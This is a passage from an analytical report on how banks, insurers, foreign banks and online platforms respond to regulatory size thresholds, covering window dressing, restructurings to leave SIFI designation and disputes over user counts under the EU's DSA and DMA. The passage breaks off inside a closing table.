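The cause of the dip makes little difference to the score's accuracy. Even if customers withdraw their business every December, a year-end figure understates the bank's size during the rest of the year. The Federal Reserve mentioned both seasonality and deliberate management of the figures in March 2026, when it proposed replacing most year-end figures with averages.

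### Effects on overnight lending

Large banks also cut back on repos at the end of each quarter, which can disrupt lending for everyone else. A repo is a short loan secured by a bond, in which the borrower sells the bond and agrees to buy it back at a slightly higher price. Banks that act as dealers borrow from firms with spare cash and lend to firms that need it. These loans enlarge a dealer's balance sheet, but the dealer can shed them quickly because most last only one night.

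*What Happens on Quarter-Ends in the Repo Market* (Bostrom, Bowman and colleagues, 2025), a Federal Reserve note, describes the effect on American interest rates. When some dealers pull back at the end of a quarter, the rest can charge a wider margin, and borrowers pay more. The note compares the average overnight repo rate with the rate the Federal Reserve pays on overnight cash from money market funds and similar firms. At the end of March 2023, after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank made banks keener to hold cash, the repo rate was 0.07 percentage points higher. In September 2024 and again at that year-end, the gap widened by as much as 0.25 points, and many borrowers paid even more.

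An extra 0.25 percentage points costs a firm that borrows $1 billion overnight about $7,000. That is not much for one night, but it is an average, and some borrowers pay more or cannot find a lender. If a financial shock came in the last days of December, dealers would already have pulled back from the market.

The swings in Europe have been larger. Repo volumes fell by about 12.5% before an ordinary quarter-end and 25% before year-end, according to Torstensson and Welz. Banks started cutting six or seven days before year-end and took more than ten days to return to normal. Average repo rates fell by 1.5 to 2 percentage points instead of rising, presumably because firms with spare cash had to accept lower rates from the few banks still willing to borrow it.

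The G-SIB surcharge cannot directly explain the cuts in March, June and September, because the score behind it uses year-end figures. The leverage ratio is a more likely cause. Naylor and colleagues report that other researchers found that European banks, which could use quarter-end figures for this ratio, withdrew from repo markets much more than banks in countries that required daily averages. The surcharge could explain at most the extra fall at year-end, and bank levies and other annual charges tied to the same date may also contribute to that fall.

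Naylor and colleagues estimated that the surcharge had increased year-end cuts in repos, but the result was only marginally significant, and it lost significance when they kept only the larger banks. Quarterly data are too coarse to track loans that last a day. Naylor and colleagues also describe a study of daily transactions in which three G-SIBs close to a threshold cut the repos that would have appeared on their year-end balance sheets, but kept up the ones that would not. Three G-SIBs farther from a threshold cut neither kind. The banks close to a threshold did what a bank managing its score would do, but the comparison covers only six banks.

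Quarter-end pressure also varies with how much cash is in the system. In late June 2026, when the Federal Reserve was adding cash by buying $10 billion of Treasury bills a month, strategists at BMO Capital Markets expected only modest pressure, according to Kitco's *Quarter-end expected to be quiet for Fed liquidity facilities* (2026).

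## Companies that restructured to leave a tier

A company can also leave a tier by selling businesses or moving them into another legal entity. These changes last longer than a year-end cut. The company usually has to explain them to shareholders and regulators, so case histories can show how it left and what reasons it gave.

We can't tell from these cases how often companies restructure to leave a tier, because journalists and regulators write about the companies that did and rarely about those that considered a sale and then accepted the rules. Nonbank systemically important financial institutions, which the Financial Stability Oversight Council placed under Federal Reserve supervision, are a partial exception because the whole group is known. The council designated AIG and GE Capital in July 2013, Prudential in September 2013 and MetLife in December 2014. All four had left the tier by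 October 2018, but only GE Capital did so by restructuring.

### GE Capital's sales

GE Capital, the finance arm of the industrial company General Electric, was lending to 57 million American consumers and more than 243,000 commercial customers at the end of 2012, according to FSOC's *Basis for the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Rescission of Its Determination* (2016). It funded some of this lending with commercial paper, which is short-term debt sold to investors that a company has to keep replacing. FSOC feared that if GE Capital got into trouble, money market funds holding its paper would take losses and face a rush of withdrawals. It also feared that GE Capital might have to sell its loans quickly, which would push down the value of similar loans at other firms.

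By the time the council released it in June 2016, GE Capital was about half its former size:

| Billions of dollars | End of 2012 | Early 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | 549 | 265 |
| Commercial paper | 43 | 5 |
| All short-term funding | 98 | 14 |
| Loans to consumers | 72 | 4 |
| Cash and easily sold assets | 57 | 77 |

GE (2016) published most of these figures when it applied for release that March, and the council's order repeats them. The council also had confidential data and consulted GE Capital's supervisors, so it did not have to rely on the company's account of the change. GE Capital had been the largest issuer of commercial paper in the United States, with 3.3% of the market. By 2016 its share was below 0.1%, and no money market fund held any of its paper.

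Most of the business continued under other owners. GE Capital's assets fell by $284 billion while it disposed of about $272 billion of assets. The disposals included Synchrony, a consumer lender with $87 billion in assets. GE sold some of Synchrony's shares to the public and exchanged the rest for its own shares. GE Capital also sold $99 billion of commercial lending and leasing and $50 billion of commercial property. Goldman Sachs took over GE Capital's last US deposits.

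GE Capital also stopped relying on short-term debt, and GE guaranteed or took over nearly all of its remaining debt. GE Capital replaced its credit lines from 54 financial institutions with a single line from GE. This partly just placed GE between GE Capital and outside lenders, because GE had its own credit lines with 44 institutions and GE Capital could draw on them through its parent. The council acknowledged that trouble at GE Capital could still affect those lenders indirectly.

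GE Capital had no numerical target like the $10 billion in assets that some banks try to stay below. The council could release it only if two-thirds of the voting members, including the chair, agreed that its distress no longer threatened US financial stability. At $265 billion, GE Capital was still more than five times the size at which banks then faced the stricter Dodd-Frank rules. To work out what would be enough, it met periodically from early 2015 with the staff of council members to discuss its plans and how far they would reduce the risk.

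Those meetings are good evidence that GE wanted to leave the tier. GE also applied for release within a year of announcing the main sales, and in *U.S. Regulators* (2016) it reported that GE Capital considered the release its biggest milestone yet. To leave Federal Reserve supervision, GE Capital gave up its US banks as well as the designation, because owning a savings bank also put it under that supervision.

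But GE gave four other reasons when it announced the plan in April 2015: conditions had changed for large finance companies that borrow in the markets, some of its units looked more valuable to other owners, buyers were paying well, and a smaller finance arm would fit better with its industrial businesses. The first reason may have been partly about regulation. Still, the Federal Reserve did not issue its final requirements for GE Capital until July 2015, three months after the announcement, so GE could not have known exactly what staying would cost. It also sold consumer lenders in Europe, which had less to do with the stability of the American financial system.

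The evidence is consistent with GE having several reasons to leave finance and designing its exit to leave the tier as well. GE expected the restructuring to let its finance arm pay the parent $35 billion in dividends, which was a good reason to shrink the arm regardless of who supervised it. No one knows how much GE would have sold without the designation.

Better Markets, an advocacy group that favours strict financial rules, argued in *FSOC's De-designation of GE Capital* (2016) that GE Capital's release proved the law worked as designed. On this view, the council wants designated companies to become less dangerous, and the prospect of release gives them a reason to do so. That is a fair description of GE Capital's case, but it fits the other three much less well.

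### MetLife's lawsuit and its spin-off

MetLife, then the largest US life insurer, left the tier by suing, without having to sell anything or change its funding. The Financial Stability Oversight Council had voted 9–1 to designate it, after a review in which MetLife submitted more than 21,000 pages of material. In March 2016, federal judge Rosemary Collyer cancelled the designation in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*.

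Collyer found that the council had broken its own published guidance in two ways. The guidance said that some criteria measure how much damage a company's distress would do and others measure how vulnerable the company is to distress. In MetLife's case, the council used all of them to measure damage and never assessed how likely MetLife was to get into trouble. The council replied that the weaknesses that make a company vulnerable also spread its distress to others, and that estimating a probability would require false precision. Those are reasonable arguments for changing the guidance, but the council insisted that it had not changed its position. The law requires an agency to give reasons for such a change, which it cannot do without admitting the change.

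The guidance also said a company threatens financial stability only if its distress would seriously damage the wider economy. Collyer found that the council had added up other firms' exposure to MetLife and assumed the damage would be severe. The council did not deduct from this total $48.7 billion of collateral, which MetLife's creditors could keep if it failed to pay. The council argued that creditors would sell the collateral and drive down prices, so the collateral would only move the danger elsewhere. Collyer answered that the council had not estimated the size of either effect.

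She also faulted the council for refusing to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The company had argued that the rules were supposed to strengthen it but could weaken it by imposing billions of dollars in regulatory costs.

Collyer rejected one of MetLife's arguments, which concerned a numerical threshold. The council can designate a company only if at least 85% of its revenue or its assets come from financial activities. More than 30% of MetLife's assets and more than 25% of its revenue were foreign, and it argued that foreign insurance was not "financial" under the wording of the law, which would have put it below 85% and out of the council's reach. The council had pointed out that when MetLife wanted to register as a financial holding company in 2000, it had certified that the vast majority of its subsidiaries did financial business.

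The judgment concerned the council's reasoning and did not establish that MetLife was safe. The council could have repaired its analysis and designated MetLife again, and it has since rewritten its guidance more than once. Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife 'Fatally Flawed;' Government Vows Appeal* (2016) reported that the government planned to appeal, and it did. In January 2018, after a change of administration, the government and MetLife jointly asked the appeals court to dismiss the case, so no higher court ruled on Collyer's reasoning.

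In January 2016, more than two months before the judgment, MetLife announced that it would separate much of its American business selling life insurance and annuities to individuals. The business became an independent company, Brighthouse Financial, in August 2017. MetLife's chief executive said the risk of higher capital requirements for a SIFI had contributed to the decision, and he also expected an independent company to be more focused and flexible.

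MetLife went ahead with the separation after it had won in court, which suggests that the designation was not its only motive. But the appeal was still pending when Brighthouse became independent, and a cautious board might have wanted protection in case MetLife lost. The separation cannot have been what won MetLife its release, because the court ruling came first.

### AIG and Prudential

AIG, the insurer that the US government rescued in 2008, had done most of its shrinking before the council designated it. Its assets fell from more than $1 trillion before the crisis to about $549 billion at the end of 2012, and then to just under $500 billion by the end of 2016. Over those last four years, AIG also sold its aircraft-leasing business and its mortgage insurer.

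In 2015 the investor Carl Icahn urged AIG to split into three companies, partly so that each would be small enough to escape the designation. AIG's management refused. In September 2017 the council voted six to three to release the company anyway, because of changes it had made and new analysis of how its distress would affect others. If AIG had split, its case would now look like proof that companies break themselves up to leave a tier.

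Prudential, another life insurer, was larger when it left the tier than when it entered. Its assets grew from about $709 billion at the end of 2012 to about $832 billion at the end of 2017, and the council released it in October 2018. The council relied mainly on a new assessment of how quickly customers would withdraw money in a crisis, what Prudential would then have to sell, and how well state insurance regulators could respond. Prudential's risk could have fallen even as its assets grew, but the company had made no change comparable to GE Capital's.

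After GE Capital's release, the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, asked whether other designated companies would have to restructure as drastically. They turned out to need much less, because by 2017 the council had new members who were more sceptical of designation, a change GE could hardly have counted on in 2015. A company could then gain as much by waiting as by selling half its assets.

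### Foreign banks that stopped having holding companies

Some foreign banks avoided American capital rules without selling anything, because the rules depended on a company's legal status, not its size. A company that owns a US bank is a bank holding company, and the Federal Reserve normally requires it to hold capital against all of its business, including any securities trading. In 2001 the Federal Reserve exempted holding companies whose foreign parents were well capitalised and well managed. The Collins Amendment, a provision of Dodd-Frank, ended this exemption from July 2015.

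The exemption had become more valuable because foreign banks had moved into securities. *Regulation of Foreign Banking Organizations* (Tarullo 2012), a speech by the Federal Reserve governor then in charge of bank supervision, reports that securities dealers owned by the ten largest foreign banks accounted for 13% of foreign banks' US assets in 1995 and 50% in 2011, excluding loans within each group. A foreign bank could thus have a large American trading business and a small American bank under the same holding company, which counted as a bank holding company only because it owned the small bank.

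Barclays, a British bank, bought Lehman Brothers' American investment bank when Lehman collapsed in 2008. Barclays' US holding company had a capital ratio of 1.37% against a required 4%, and would have needed about $12 billion more capital, according to Institutional Investor. Barclays instead moved its credit card bank to a separate company supervised by the FDIC, so the old holding company no longer owned a bank. The investment bank stayed under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Barclays described the old holding company as a bank holding company in its June 2010 accounts but not in its December accounts, so the change happened in the second half of the year.

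Deutsche Bank did much the same with Taunus, its main American subsidiary. Taunus had $373 billion in assets, as The Local reported in *Deutsche Bank plans restructuring to dodge US regulations* (2011), but the bank it owned had only about $18 billion in deposits, according to Institutional Investor. On February 1, 2012, Deutsche Bank moved that bank out of Taunus. Taunus kept the securities business, and the capital rules for bank holding companies no longer covered it. Deutsche Bank had estimated internally in 2010 that Taunus might need almost $20 billion more capital, according to Treasury & Risk (2012).

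The motive is clearer here than at GE Capital, because the businesses did not change and no sale price or new strategy could explain the reorganisation. The banks were still reluctant to admit it. A Barclays spokesperson declined to call the reorganisation a direct response to Dodd-Frank, according to a blog post, *Foreign Banks Seek Ways to Avoid U.S. Federal Reserve Regulations on Capital Requirements* (2011). Deutsche Bank told Fortune that it was streamlining its structure (*European banks try to get around Dodd-Frank*, 2012).

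A banking source quoted in the Risk.net article *Deutsche restructures Taunus to avoid unnecessary capital movement* denied that Deutsche Bank was evading the rules. The source said the bank only wanted to avoid putting billions of dollars into a holding company that had no use for them. The rule would have required the bank to put capital into that company, so the denial comes close to confirming that the bank restructured to avoid the requirement.

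The banks had an argument on the merits. Fortune noted that the change did not reduce the total capital Deutsche Bank had to hold worldwide, only how much of it had to be in the United States. Regulators cared about the location because a foreign parent, or its government, might refuse to send money abroad in a crisis. According to Treasury & Risk, the Federal Reserve made $538 billion of emergency loans to the American units of European banks during the last crisis.

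### A threshold for foreign banks' subsidiaries

Federal Reserve governor Daniel Tarullo said in November 2012 that the strength of American capital rules now depended on how foreign banks chose to organise themselves. He proposed to take that choice away from the largest ones. American Banker noted in *Fed's Tarullo to Barclays and Deutsche Bank* that newspapers read the speech as a rebuke to those two banks.

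The Federal Reserve's final rule, *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies and Foreign Banking Organizations* (2014), requires a foreign bank with at least $50 billion in US assets outside its branches to put all its American subsidiaries under one intermediate holding company. The holding company must meet capital, stress-testing and other requirements like those for an American bank holding company, whether or not it owns a bank. The Federal Reserve had originally proposed a $10 billion threshold.

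Banks had to comply by July 2016, so Barclays and Deutsche Bank had avoided the effects of the exemption's end for only about a year, although they also hadn't had to build up the capital beforehand. By 2018, Barclays' American bank and securities dealer were again under one holding company (Federal Reserve order, 2018).

The new rule closed one way for foreign banks to avoid the requirement but left two others. First, a bank could move assets from its US subsidiaries to its US branches, which the rule did not count because a branch is legally part of the foreign parent and has no separate capital. For example, a bank with $60 billion in US subsidiaries and $90 billion in US branches has to form an intermediate holding company. If it moves $15 billion from the subsidiaries to the branches, it no longer has to, though it still has $150 billion in the country. Second, a bank could book business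 with American customers in London or Zurich.

*The new US intermediate holding companies* (2018), by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, comes closest to counting such moves. In 2014 the Federal Reserve listed 17 foreign banks that might need to form an intermediate holding company, and five of them ended up below the $50 billion threshold. One of the five, Royal Bank of Scotland, had already promised its main owner, the British government, that it would shrink. Another, Mizuho, still expected to form a holding company later. The clearest case of avoidance is Société Générale, a French bank that was above the threshold in June 2015 and below it by the end of the year.

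Banks far above the $50 billion threshold shrank too. Taunus had $355 billion in assets at the end of 2011, and the intermediate holding company that Deutsche Bank formed in 2016 had $203 billion. The aim of getting under $50 billion can't by itself explain a cut that left $203 billion. But the new rule also required a company above the threshold to hold more capital for each additional dollar of assets, so even a bank too large to leave the tier could save money by shrinking. In the terms of bunching theory, the rule combined a notch at $50 billion with a charge that continued above it. Deutsche Bank may also have had other reasons to shrink over those five years.

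### Assets that moved to branches and abroad

BIS compared five foreign banks that had to create a holding company with others that already had one and had adapted to American capital rules long ago. In the year to September 2017, the new holding companies reduced their assets by about $100 billion, or 10%, while the other group's assets stayed the same. The fall was similar in quarterly averages and quarter-end figures, so the banks were not just shrinking temporarily for reporting dates.

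Some of the assets apparently went to branches. From the end of 2015 to September 2017, the American branches of the banks with new holding companies grew by 16%, compared with 6% in the other group. At the slower rate, they would have had $58 billion less in assets. Some assets may also have moved abroad. Among all banks from the home countries of those with new holding companies, the share of American claims that were international, and so mostly booked outside the United States, rose from 24% in 2014 to 33% in 2017. In the other group's home countries, it rose only from 43% to 45%. These figures cover every bank in a country, so they are weaker evidence than the branch figures.

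*Foreign banks' asset reallocation* (Paligorova and Temesvary, 2021) made a similar comparison with quarterly reports from 14 banks. It used the end of 2015 as the turning point, because by then the banks knew what structure they would need. After that date, branch assets at the banks that had to create a holding company, or had shrunk to avoid it, rose by about 27% relative to those at the other banks. Assets in the subsidiaries that the rule covered fell by about 20%. Most of the assets that moved came from dealing in government bonds, repos, and US loans and commercial paper funding.

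Paligorova and Temesvary's estimate for branches is much larger than the ten-percentage-point gap that BIS found. BIS added up the dollars in each group, so large banks dominate its result, whereas Paligorova and Temesvary gave each bank equal weight and adjusted for its total US assets. With 14 banks, the margin of error is also wide, and the fall in subsidiary assets is only borderline statistically significant. The direction is the same in both studies, and it did not depend on the two banks that had avoided the rule altogether.

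Both studies have a weakness that BIS points out. The banks that already had holding companies did more ordinary lending, and those that had to create one did more trading. Anything that made trading less profitable after 2015 would have shrunk the second group more, even without the rule. That could explain the smaller subsidiaries, but not why the same banks' branches grew faster.

The cuts continued after the deadline. Credit Suisse shrank its American holding company by $84 billion in 2017, Barclays by $43 billion and Deutsche Bank by $37 billion, according to Risk.net's *Foreign bank IHCs shed US assets in 2017*. The cuts raised the three holding companies' capital ratios before the next stress tests. A later Risk.net article, *Top US-based foreign banks shrink systemic footprints*, put the total fall since September 2016 at 40%. By then the cuts had made the three small and simple enough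 that the Federal Reserve planned to drop them from a second tier, the list of firms under its closest supervision.

In 2019 the Federal Reserve adjusted the tiers for foreign banks when it introduced new categories for American ones. For duties such as risk management and internal liquidity tests, it set a foreign bank's category by its combined US operations, including its branches. The bank in the example would still have $150 billion by that measure after its $15 billion transfer, so it would gain nothing. The 2014 rule had already applied some duties to foreign banks with $50 billion in combined US assets.

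Capital requirements, however, still depended on the intermediate holding company, and the $50 billion threshold for forming one still excluded assets held in branches. GlobalCapital reported in *Fed dodges branch question with new foreign bank rules, leaves six firms in limbo* that the Federal Reserve's proposals left open whether to impose new capital and liquidity rules on the branches themselves. Transferring assets to a branch therefore still helped with capital requirements, the most expensive duty, though it no longer helped with some others.

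### Whether the activity ended, was sold or was relabelled

The cases look alike if one asks only whether a company left its tier. They differ in what became of the business that had put it there:

| Company | How it left or avoided the tier | What became of the business |
|---|---|---|
| GE Capital, 2016 | Sales, new funding and a council vote | Most lending changed owner; most short-term borrowing ended |
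| MetLife, 2016 | Court judgment | Continued; part of it later became Brighthouse |
| AIG, 2017 | Council vote | Mostly continued, after some sales |
| Prudential, 2018 | Council vote | Continued and grew |
| Barclays, 2010 | Separated its US bank from its investment bank | Continued in different legal entities |
| Deutsche Bank, 2012 | Moved its US bank out of Taunus | Continued in different legal entities |
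| Société Générale, 2015 | Cut subsidiary assets below $50 billion | Unclear how much ended and how much moved |

Very little activity clearly ended when these companies restructured. The best example of activity that did end is GE Capital's short-term borrowing, but the buyers of its loans still had to finance them. Whether such sales made the financial system safer depends on who the buyers were and how they funded themselves, and the seller's balance sheet doesn't include that information.

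The easiest method was to change the legal entity. Deutsche Bank removed $373 billion in assets from the scope of a capital rule by moving a bank with $18 billion in deposits, while GE Capital needed more than a year of large sales and a two-thirds vote of the council. Bunching theory predicts this, since firms respond most where the measured attribute is easiest to change. Relying on legal structure also made the reorganisations easy to undo. The Federal Reserve could bring Barclays and Deutsche Bank back under its capital rules by redefining which companies had to be grouped together, but it had no comparable way to reassemble GE Capital.

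## Disputes over user counts and designation in EU platform law

Two EU laws decide which online services face extra duties based on how many users they have. User counts are much easier to dispute than a bank's total assets, which banks and their supervisors rarely disagree about.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) deals with illegal content and other harms to society. Its strictest tier, for "very large online platforms" and "very large online search engines", applies to services that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU over six months. That is about 10% of the EU's population, and the European Commission must adjust the number if the population changes by 5% or more. A company in this tier must assess and reduce the risks its service poses, pay for an independent audit, publish a searchable archive of its advertisements and give researchers access to data. In 2026 the Commission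 fined the Chinese shopping sites Temu and AliExpress €200 million and €550 million under the DSA, according to its list of designated services.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) deals with competition. It restricts "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and consumers, such as an app store. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets these tests:

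| What the DMA measures | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Size of the company | EU turnover of €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of €75 billion in the last year, with the same service in at least three member states |
| Users of the service | 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
| Duration | Both user figures met in each of the last three years |

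The DSA and the DMA both use a threshold of 45 million users. Under the DSA, a service that reaches it is classed as very large, and the company can dispute only the count or the law itself. The DMA also lets a company accept the numbers and try to show that its service is not an important gateway.

### Who counts as a user

The DSA counts anyone who sees content on a platform at least once in the month as a user, even if they have no account and don't click on or buy anything. For a search engine, a user is someone who enters a query and sees results.

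Companies make the first count of their own users. Platforms and search engines had to publish their numbers by February 17, 2023 and every six months after that, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission reminds online platforms and search engines of obligation*. The Commission used those figures for its first 19 designations in April 2023, according to *DSA* (Lacourt, 2023). It can ask a company to explain its figure and can use other evidence, but it had set no binding method for counting users when the first figures were due.

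Visitors who don't log in are the hardest to count. If 30 million people use a site and half of them visit on both a phone and a laptop without logging in, a company that counts devices gets 45 million users and enters the tier, while one that counts people gets 30 million. Under the DSA, companies should count each person once where possible, but they don't have to track people to do so. They may also leave out bots if they can do it without extra tracking.

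Counting logged-out visitors can make a large difference. The Commission lists LinkedIn with 45.2 million logged-in users, barely above the threshold, and 132.5 million logged-out site visits. The two figures can't simply be added, because one person can make many visits, but counting even a small share of those visitors would put LinkedIn well above the threshold.

In 2023 Facebook reported 255 million users, counting only registered users who had logged in. Access Now, a digital rights group, compared this with a figure of more than 400 million in its *Mapping of Very Large Online Platforms (VLOPs)* (2023). The larger figure covered all of Europe, including many people outside the EU, so the gap doesn't prove that Facebook undercounted. The French headcount comparison avoided this problem by applying one definition to both sources.

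Companies with far more than 45 million users still have a reason to keep their counts low, because the yearly fee that pays for the Commission's supervision rises with the number of users. Meta and TikTok challenged their fees, and in September 2025 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, annulled them. It did so because the Commission had set its method for estimating user numbers in the fee decisions, when the DSA required a formal act of general application. The court kept the fees in force for up to a year so that the Commission could correct this. The ruling did not affect the platforms' designations.

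### Zalando's 83 million visitors

Zalando, a German fashion retailer, brought the first challenge to a DSA designation. It sells its own stock and lets other sellers offer products on its site through a Partner Programme. Only the Partner Programme makes Zalando an online platform under the DSA, because a shop that describes only its own goods does not host anyone else's information.

More than 83 million people a month used Zalando's site, but the company argued that only about 30 million of them should count. It reached this estimate by attributing users to its partners in proportion to their share of sales by value.

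Sales are a poor measure of how many people see partners' listings. A shopper who looks at ten jackets from partners and then buys one from Zalando has seen the partners' listings but adds nothing to their sales. If every visitor saw both Zalando's and partners' products, the right user count would be 83 million, however little the partners sold.

The General Court ruled against Zalando on September 3, 2025. Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen partners' listings, so the Commission could treat all of them as having done so (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal*, 2025). The site's design contributed to the problem because, when Zalando and a partner sold the same product, shoppers saw a single page for it and learned who the seller was only after choosing a size.

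The figure of 83 million is almost certainly too high, since some visitors must have seen only Zalando's own goods. But the Commission needed only 45 million, or 54% of the visitors, and it is hard to believe that fewer than that saw even one product from other sellers, who made about a third of the sales. The ruling also gives companies a reason to collect better data. If the court had made the Commission prove which visitors saw other sellers' products, a company could have stayed out of the tier by not measuring this.

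Zalando has a better argument about consistency. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, Zalando's chief executive complained that the Commission had counted visitors when designating Zalando but users when designating other companies. Facebook counted logged-in users, which suggests his complaint had some merit, although Facebook would have been far above 45 million by any method.

Zalando appealed to the Court of Justice on November 13, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*. MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026) summarises the appeal's six grounds, which include claims that the lower court wrongly presumed exposure and reversed the burden of proof. The Court of Justice can consider only questions of law, so it will not recount the users, but it could decide the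 important question of who has to prove the count. Zalando now reports 26.8 million monthly users for third-party content and 74.5 million for its own retail business.

### Amazon's attack on the threshold itself

Amazon argued that the threshold was unlawful for online marketplaces. Disputing its user count would not have helped, because it had published a statement that its shop had more than 45 million EU users, and the Commission's list now gives 181.3 million. The EU General Court rejected Amazon's argument on November 19, 2025, in *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), and defended the use of a single number in detail.

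Amazon argued that size is a bad proxy for risk. It said that sellers of illegal products mostly use small marketplaces, because large ones have reputations to protect. The court replied that a marketplace with 45 million users can expose a large part of the population to illegal products, and that good checks in the past do not rule this out in the future.

Amazon also said that lawmakers could have considered each platform's social and economic effects, or let companies rebut a presumption as they can under the DMA. It argued that examining platforms individually would not have been a great burden, because so few are near this size. The Commission had considered such criteria when drafting the law but rejected them because they would make designation slower, costlier and less predictable. Amazon did not dispute the extra time and cost, and the court found that they were enough to justify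 the single number.

The court was less convincing about platforms that operate in one country. A site that everyone in Hungary used would have fewer than 10 million users, so the strictest tier would not cover it even if it could sway a Hungarian election. The court answered that such a site is less likely to create risks for the EU as a whole. That is true, but many of the elections the DSA is meant to protect are national.

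EU courts give lawmakers wide discretion on questions such as where to set a threshold, and overturn a rule only if it is "manifestly inappropriate". The judges therefore did not decide whether 45 million was the best number. They accepted that the duties interfere with Amazon's freedom to conduct a business, but found the interference justified.

In September 2023 the president of the General Court suspended Amazon's obligation to publish the advertising archive while the case continued. The vice-president of the Court of Justice cancelled that suspension in March 2024. Amazon's other duties applied throughout.

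Both sides have appealed the 2025 judgment. Amazon wants to overturn the result, as Tar (2026) reported in *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*. The Commission won but argues that the judges should not have let Amazon use the case to attack some of the DSA's provisions, according to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026). If the Commission succeeds, companies will find it harder to challenge the duties that follow from designation by contesting the designation itself.

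### Services that report fewer than 45 million

Telegram, a messaging service, reported 41 million EU users in February 2024. When the next figure was due in August, it said only that it had "significantly fewer" than 45 million. The Commission said it would look into the count, but Telegram was still not on the Commission's list of designated platforms on November 6, 2026.

Telegram may well be right, because the DSA's platform rules cover its public channels and groups but not private messages, so people who use Telegram only to write to friends don't count. The Commission applied the same distinction to WhatsApp, which it designated in January 2026 because its Channels feature had 51.7 million users. Many more people use WhatsApp for private messages. A company with a mixed service therefore has to decide which features are public before it can count its users, and outsiders cannot easily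 check that decision.

A service that reports a low number of users can still be designated. Pornhub declared 33 million EU users in 2023, and the Commission designated it that December. The Commission's list gives Pornhub's count as "above 45" million and marks this as the Commission's own finding.

Stripchat, another pornography site, joined the list on the same day and is the only service to have left it. The DSA requires the Commission to end a designation if the service stays below 45 million users for an uninterrupted year. The Commission ended Stripchat's designation on May 27, 2025, and the site's extra duties ended four months later. The Commission opened an investigation into Stripchat on the day it ended the designation, and issued preliminary findings against it in March 2026.

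Only 28 services are designated, too few to test for bunching as economists do with banks. A few cases suggest that companies near the threshold don't routinely understate their user counts. Roblox, a gaming platform, declared 46.6 million users before its designation in August 2026. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, notes that only the pornography site XNXX, at exactly 45 million, is closer to the threshold. A count 3.5% lower would have kept Roblox out of the tier, and a stricter filter for bots or duplicate accounts might have produced one. Roblox may have declared the higher count because it expected the Commission to check.

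### ChatGPT as a search engine

The European Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox on August 31, 2026. The Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* states that all three had declared at least 45 million users. ChatGPT's figure of 159.1 million covers only people who use its search function.

The DSA has no category for chatbots. The Commission called ChatGPT a hybrid service that qualifies as a search engine because it can answer questions by searching the web. The count of 159.1 million users excludes people who chat with the model without searching. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes that figure as only a portion of ChatGPT's EU users.

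This leaves open which parts of ChatGPT the duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that a company must assess risks from its service and "related systems", and they think the chat function could qualify as one. The question matters because the search and chat functions use the same underlying models. OpenAI could accept the designation and still argue that a harmful conversation in which ChatGPT never searched the web falls outside it.

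OpenAI gained time without having to dispute its user count. It reported 120.4 million search users for the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold, but the Commission took most of another year to designate the service. The extra duties will not apply until January 2027.

### Conceding the numbers under the DMA

The Commission named the first six gatekeepers on September 5, 2023, including ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. ByteDance met the size test through its worldwide market value. It argued that this value came mainly from its business in China and was therefore weak evidence of its power in Europe. It also described TikTok as the kind of company the DMA was supposed to help, a challenger to Meta and Google.

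In *Bytedance Ltd v European Commission* (2024), the EU General Court rejected both arguments. It held that ByteDance's high global value and large number of European users showed that it had the money and the potential to profit from those users. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Bytedance's action dismissed by the CJEU*, the judges accepted that TikTok had been a challenger in 2018 but found that it had since strengthened its position, even though Meta and Google had launched rival short-video services.

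ByteDance asked for a fast-track procedure, and the court ruled on July 17, 2024, eight months after the company sued. TikTok still had to comply with the DMA from March 2024, because the court had refused to suspend the designation while the case was pending.

Apple tried to divide its user counts by telling the Commission that it ran five App Stores, one for each kind of device, and three Safari browsers. It said that only the iPhone versions were large enough to qualify. The Commission treated each product as a single service because people use it for the same purpose on every device, and it noted that Apple's own marketing presented Safari as the same browser everywhere. Apple would have been a gatekeeper either way, so the dispute was about how many of its products the duties would cover. If the Commission had accepted the argument, other companies could have split a service with 100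 million users into three, each below the 45 million threshold.

Companies did much better when they accepted the user counts and argued that a service was unimportant to businesses. Apple argued this for its messaging service, iMessage, and Microsoft for its Bing search engine, Edge browser and advertising service. The Commission investigated all four for five months and decided in February 2024 not to designate any. It had already accepted similar arguments about Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's browser, and later in 2024 it accepted them for the social network X and for the advertising services of X and TikTok.

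Bing passes the user threshold in both laws. Under the DSA, its 119 million monthly EU users are enough to put it in the strictest tier. Under the DMA, the Commission could also consider that businesses need Bing much less than they need Google Search. The DMA's approach probably gives the better answer for Bing, but it took a five-month investigation, and the DSA's drafters wanted to avoid that kind of delay.

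Meta got Facebook Marketplace, Facebook's classified advertisements section, out of the DMA by reducing its number of business users. In 2023 Meta had argued without success that Marketplace mainly connected consumers with each other. It asked the Commission to reconsider in March 2024, and by then it had begun to act against businesses that used Marketplace to sell to consumers. The Commission found that Marketplace had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024 and removed the designation on April 23, 2025.

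This was at least partly a real response, since Meta changed who could use the service. Businesses that lost access may have gone elsewhere, but some could have kept selling by posing as private individuals. In that case, the count of business users would have fallen more than business activity on the service.

### How often a challenge succeeded

| Service | Basis of the challenge or change | Result | Time since designation | Duties in the meantime |
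|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zalando | Number of users | Lost in the General Court, then appealed | 28 months | Applied |
| Amazon Store | Lawfulness of the threshold | Lost in the General Court, then appealed | 31 months | Applied, except one that the court suspended for six months |
| TikTok (DMA) | Importance of the service | Lost in the General Court | 10 months | Applied from March 2024 |
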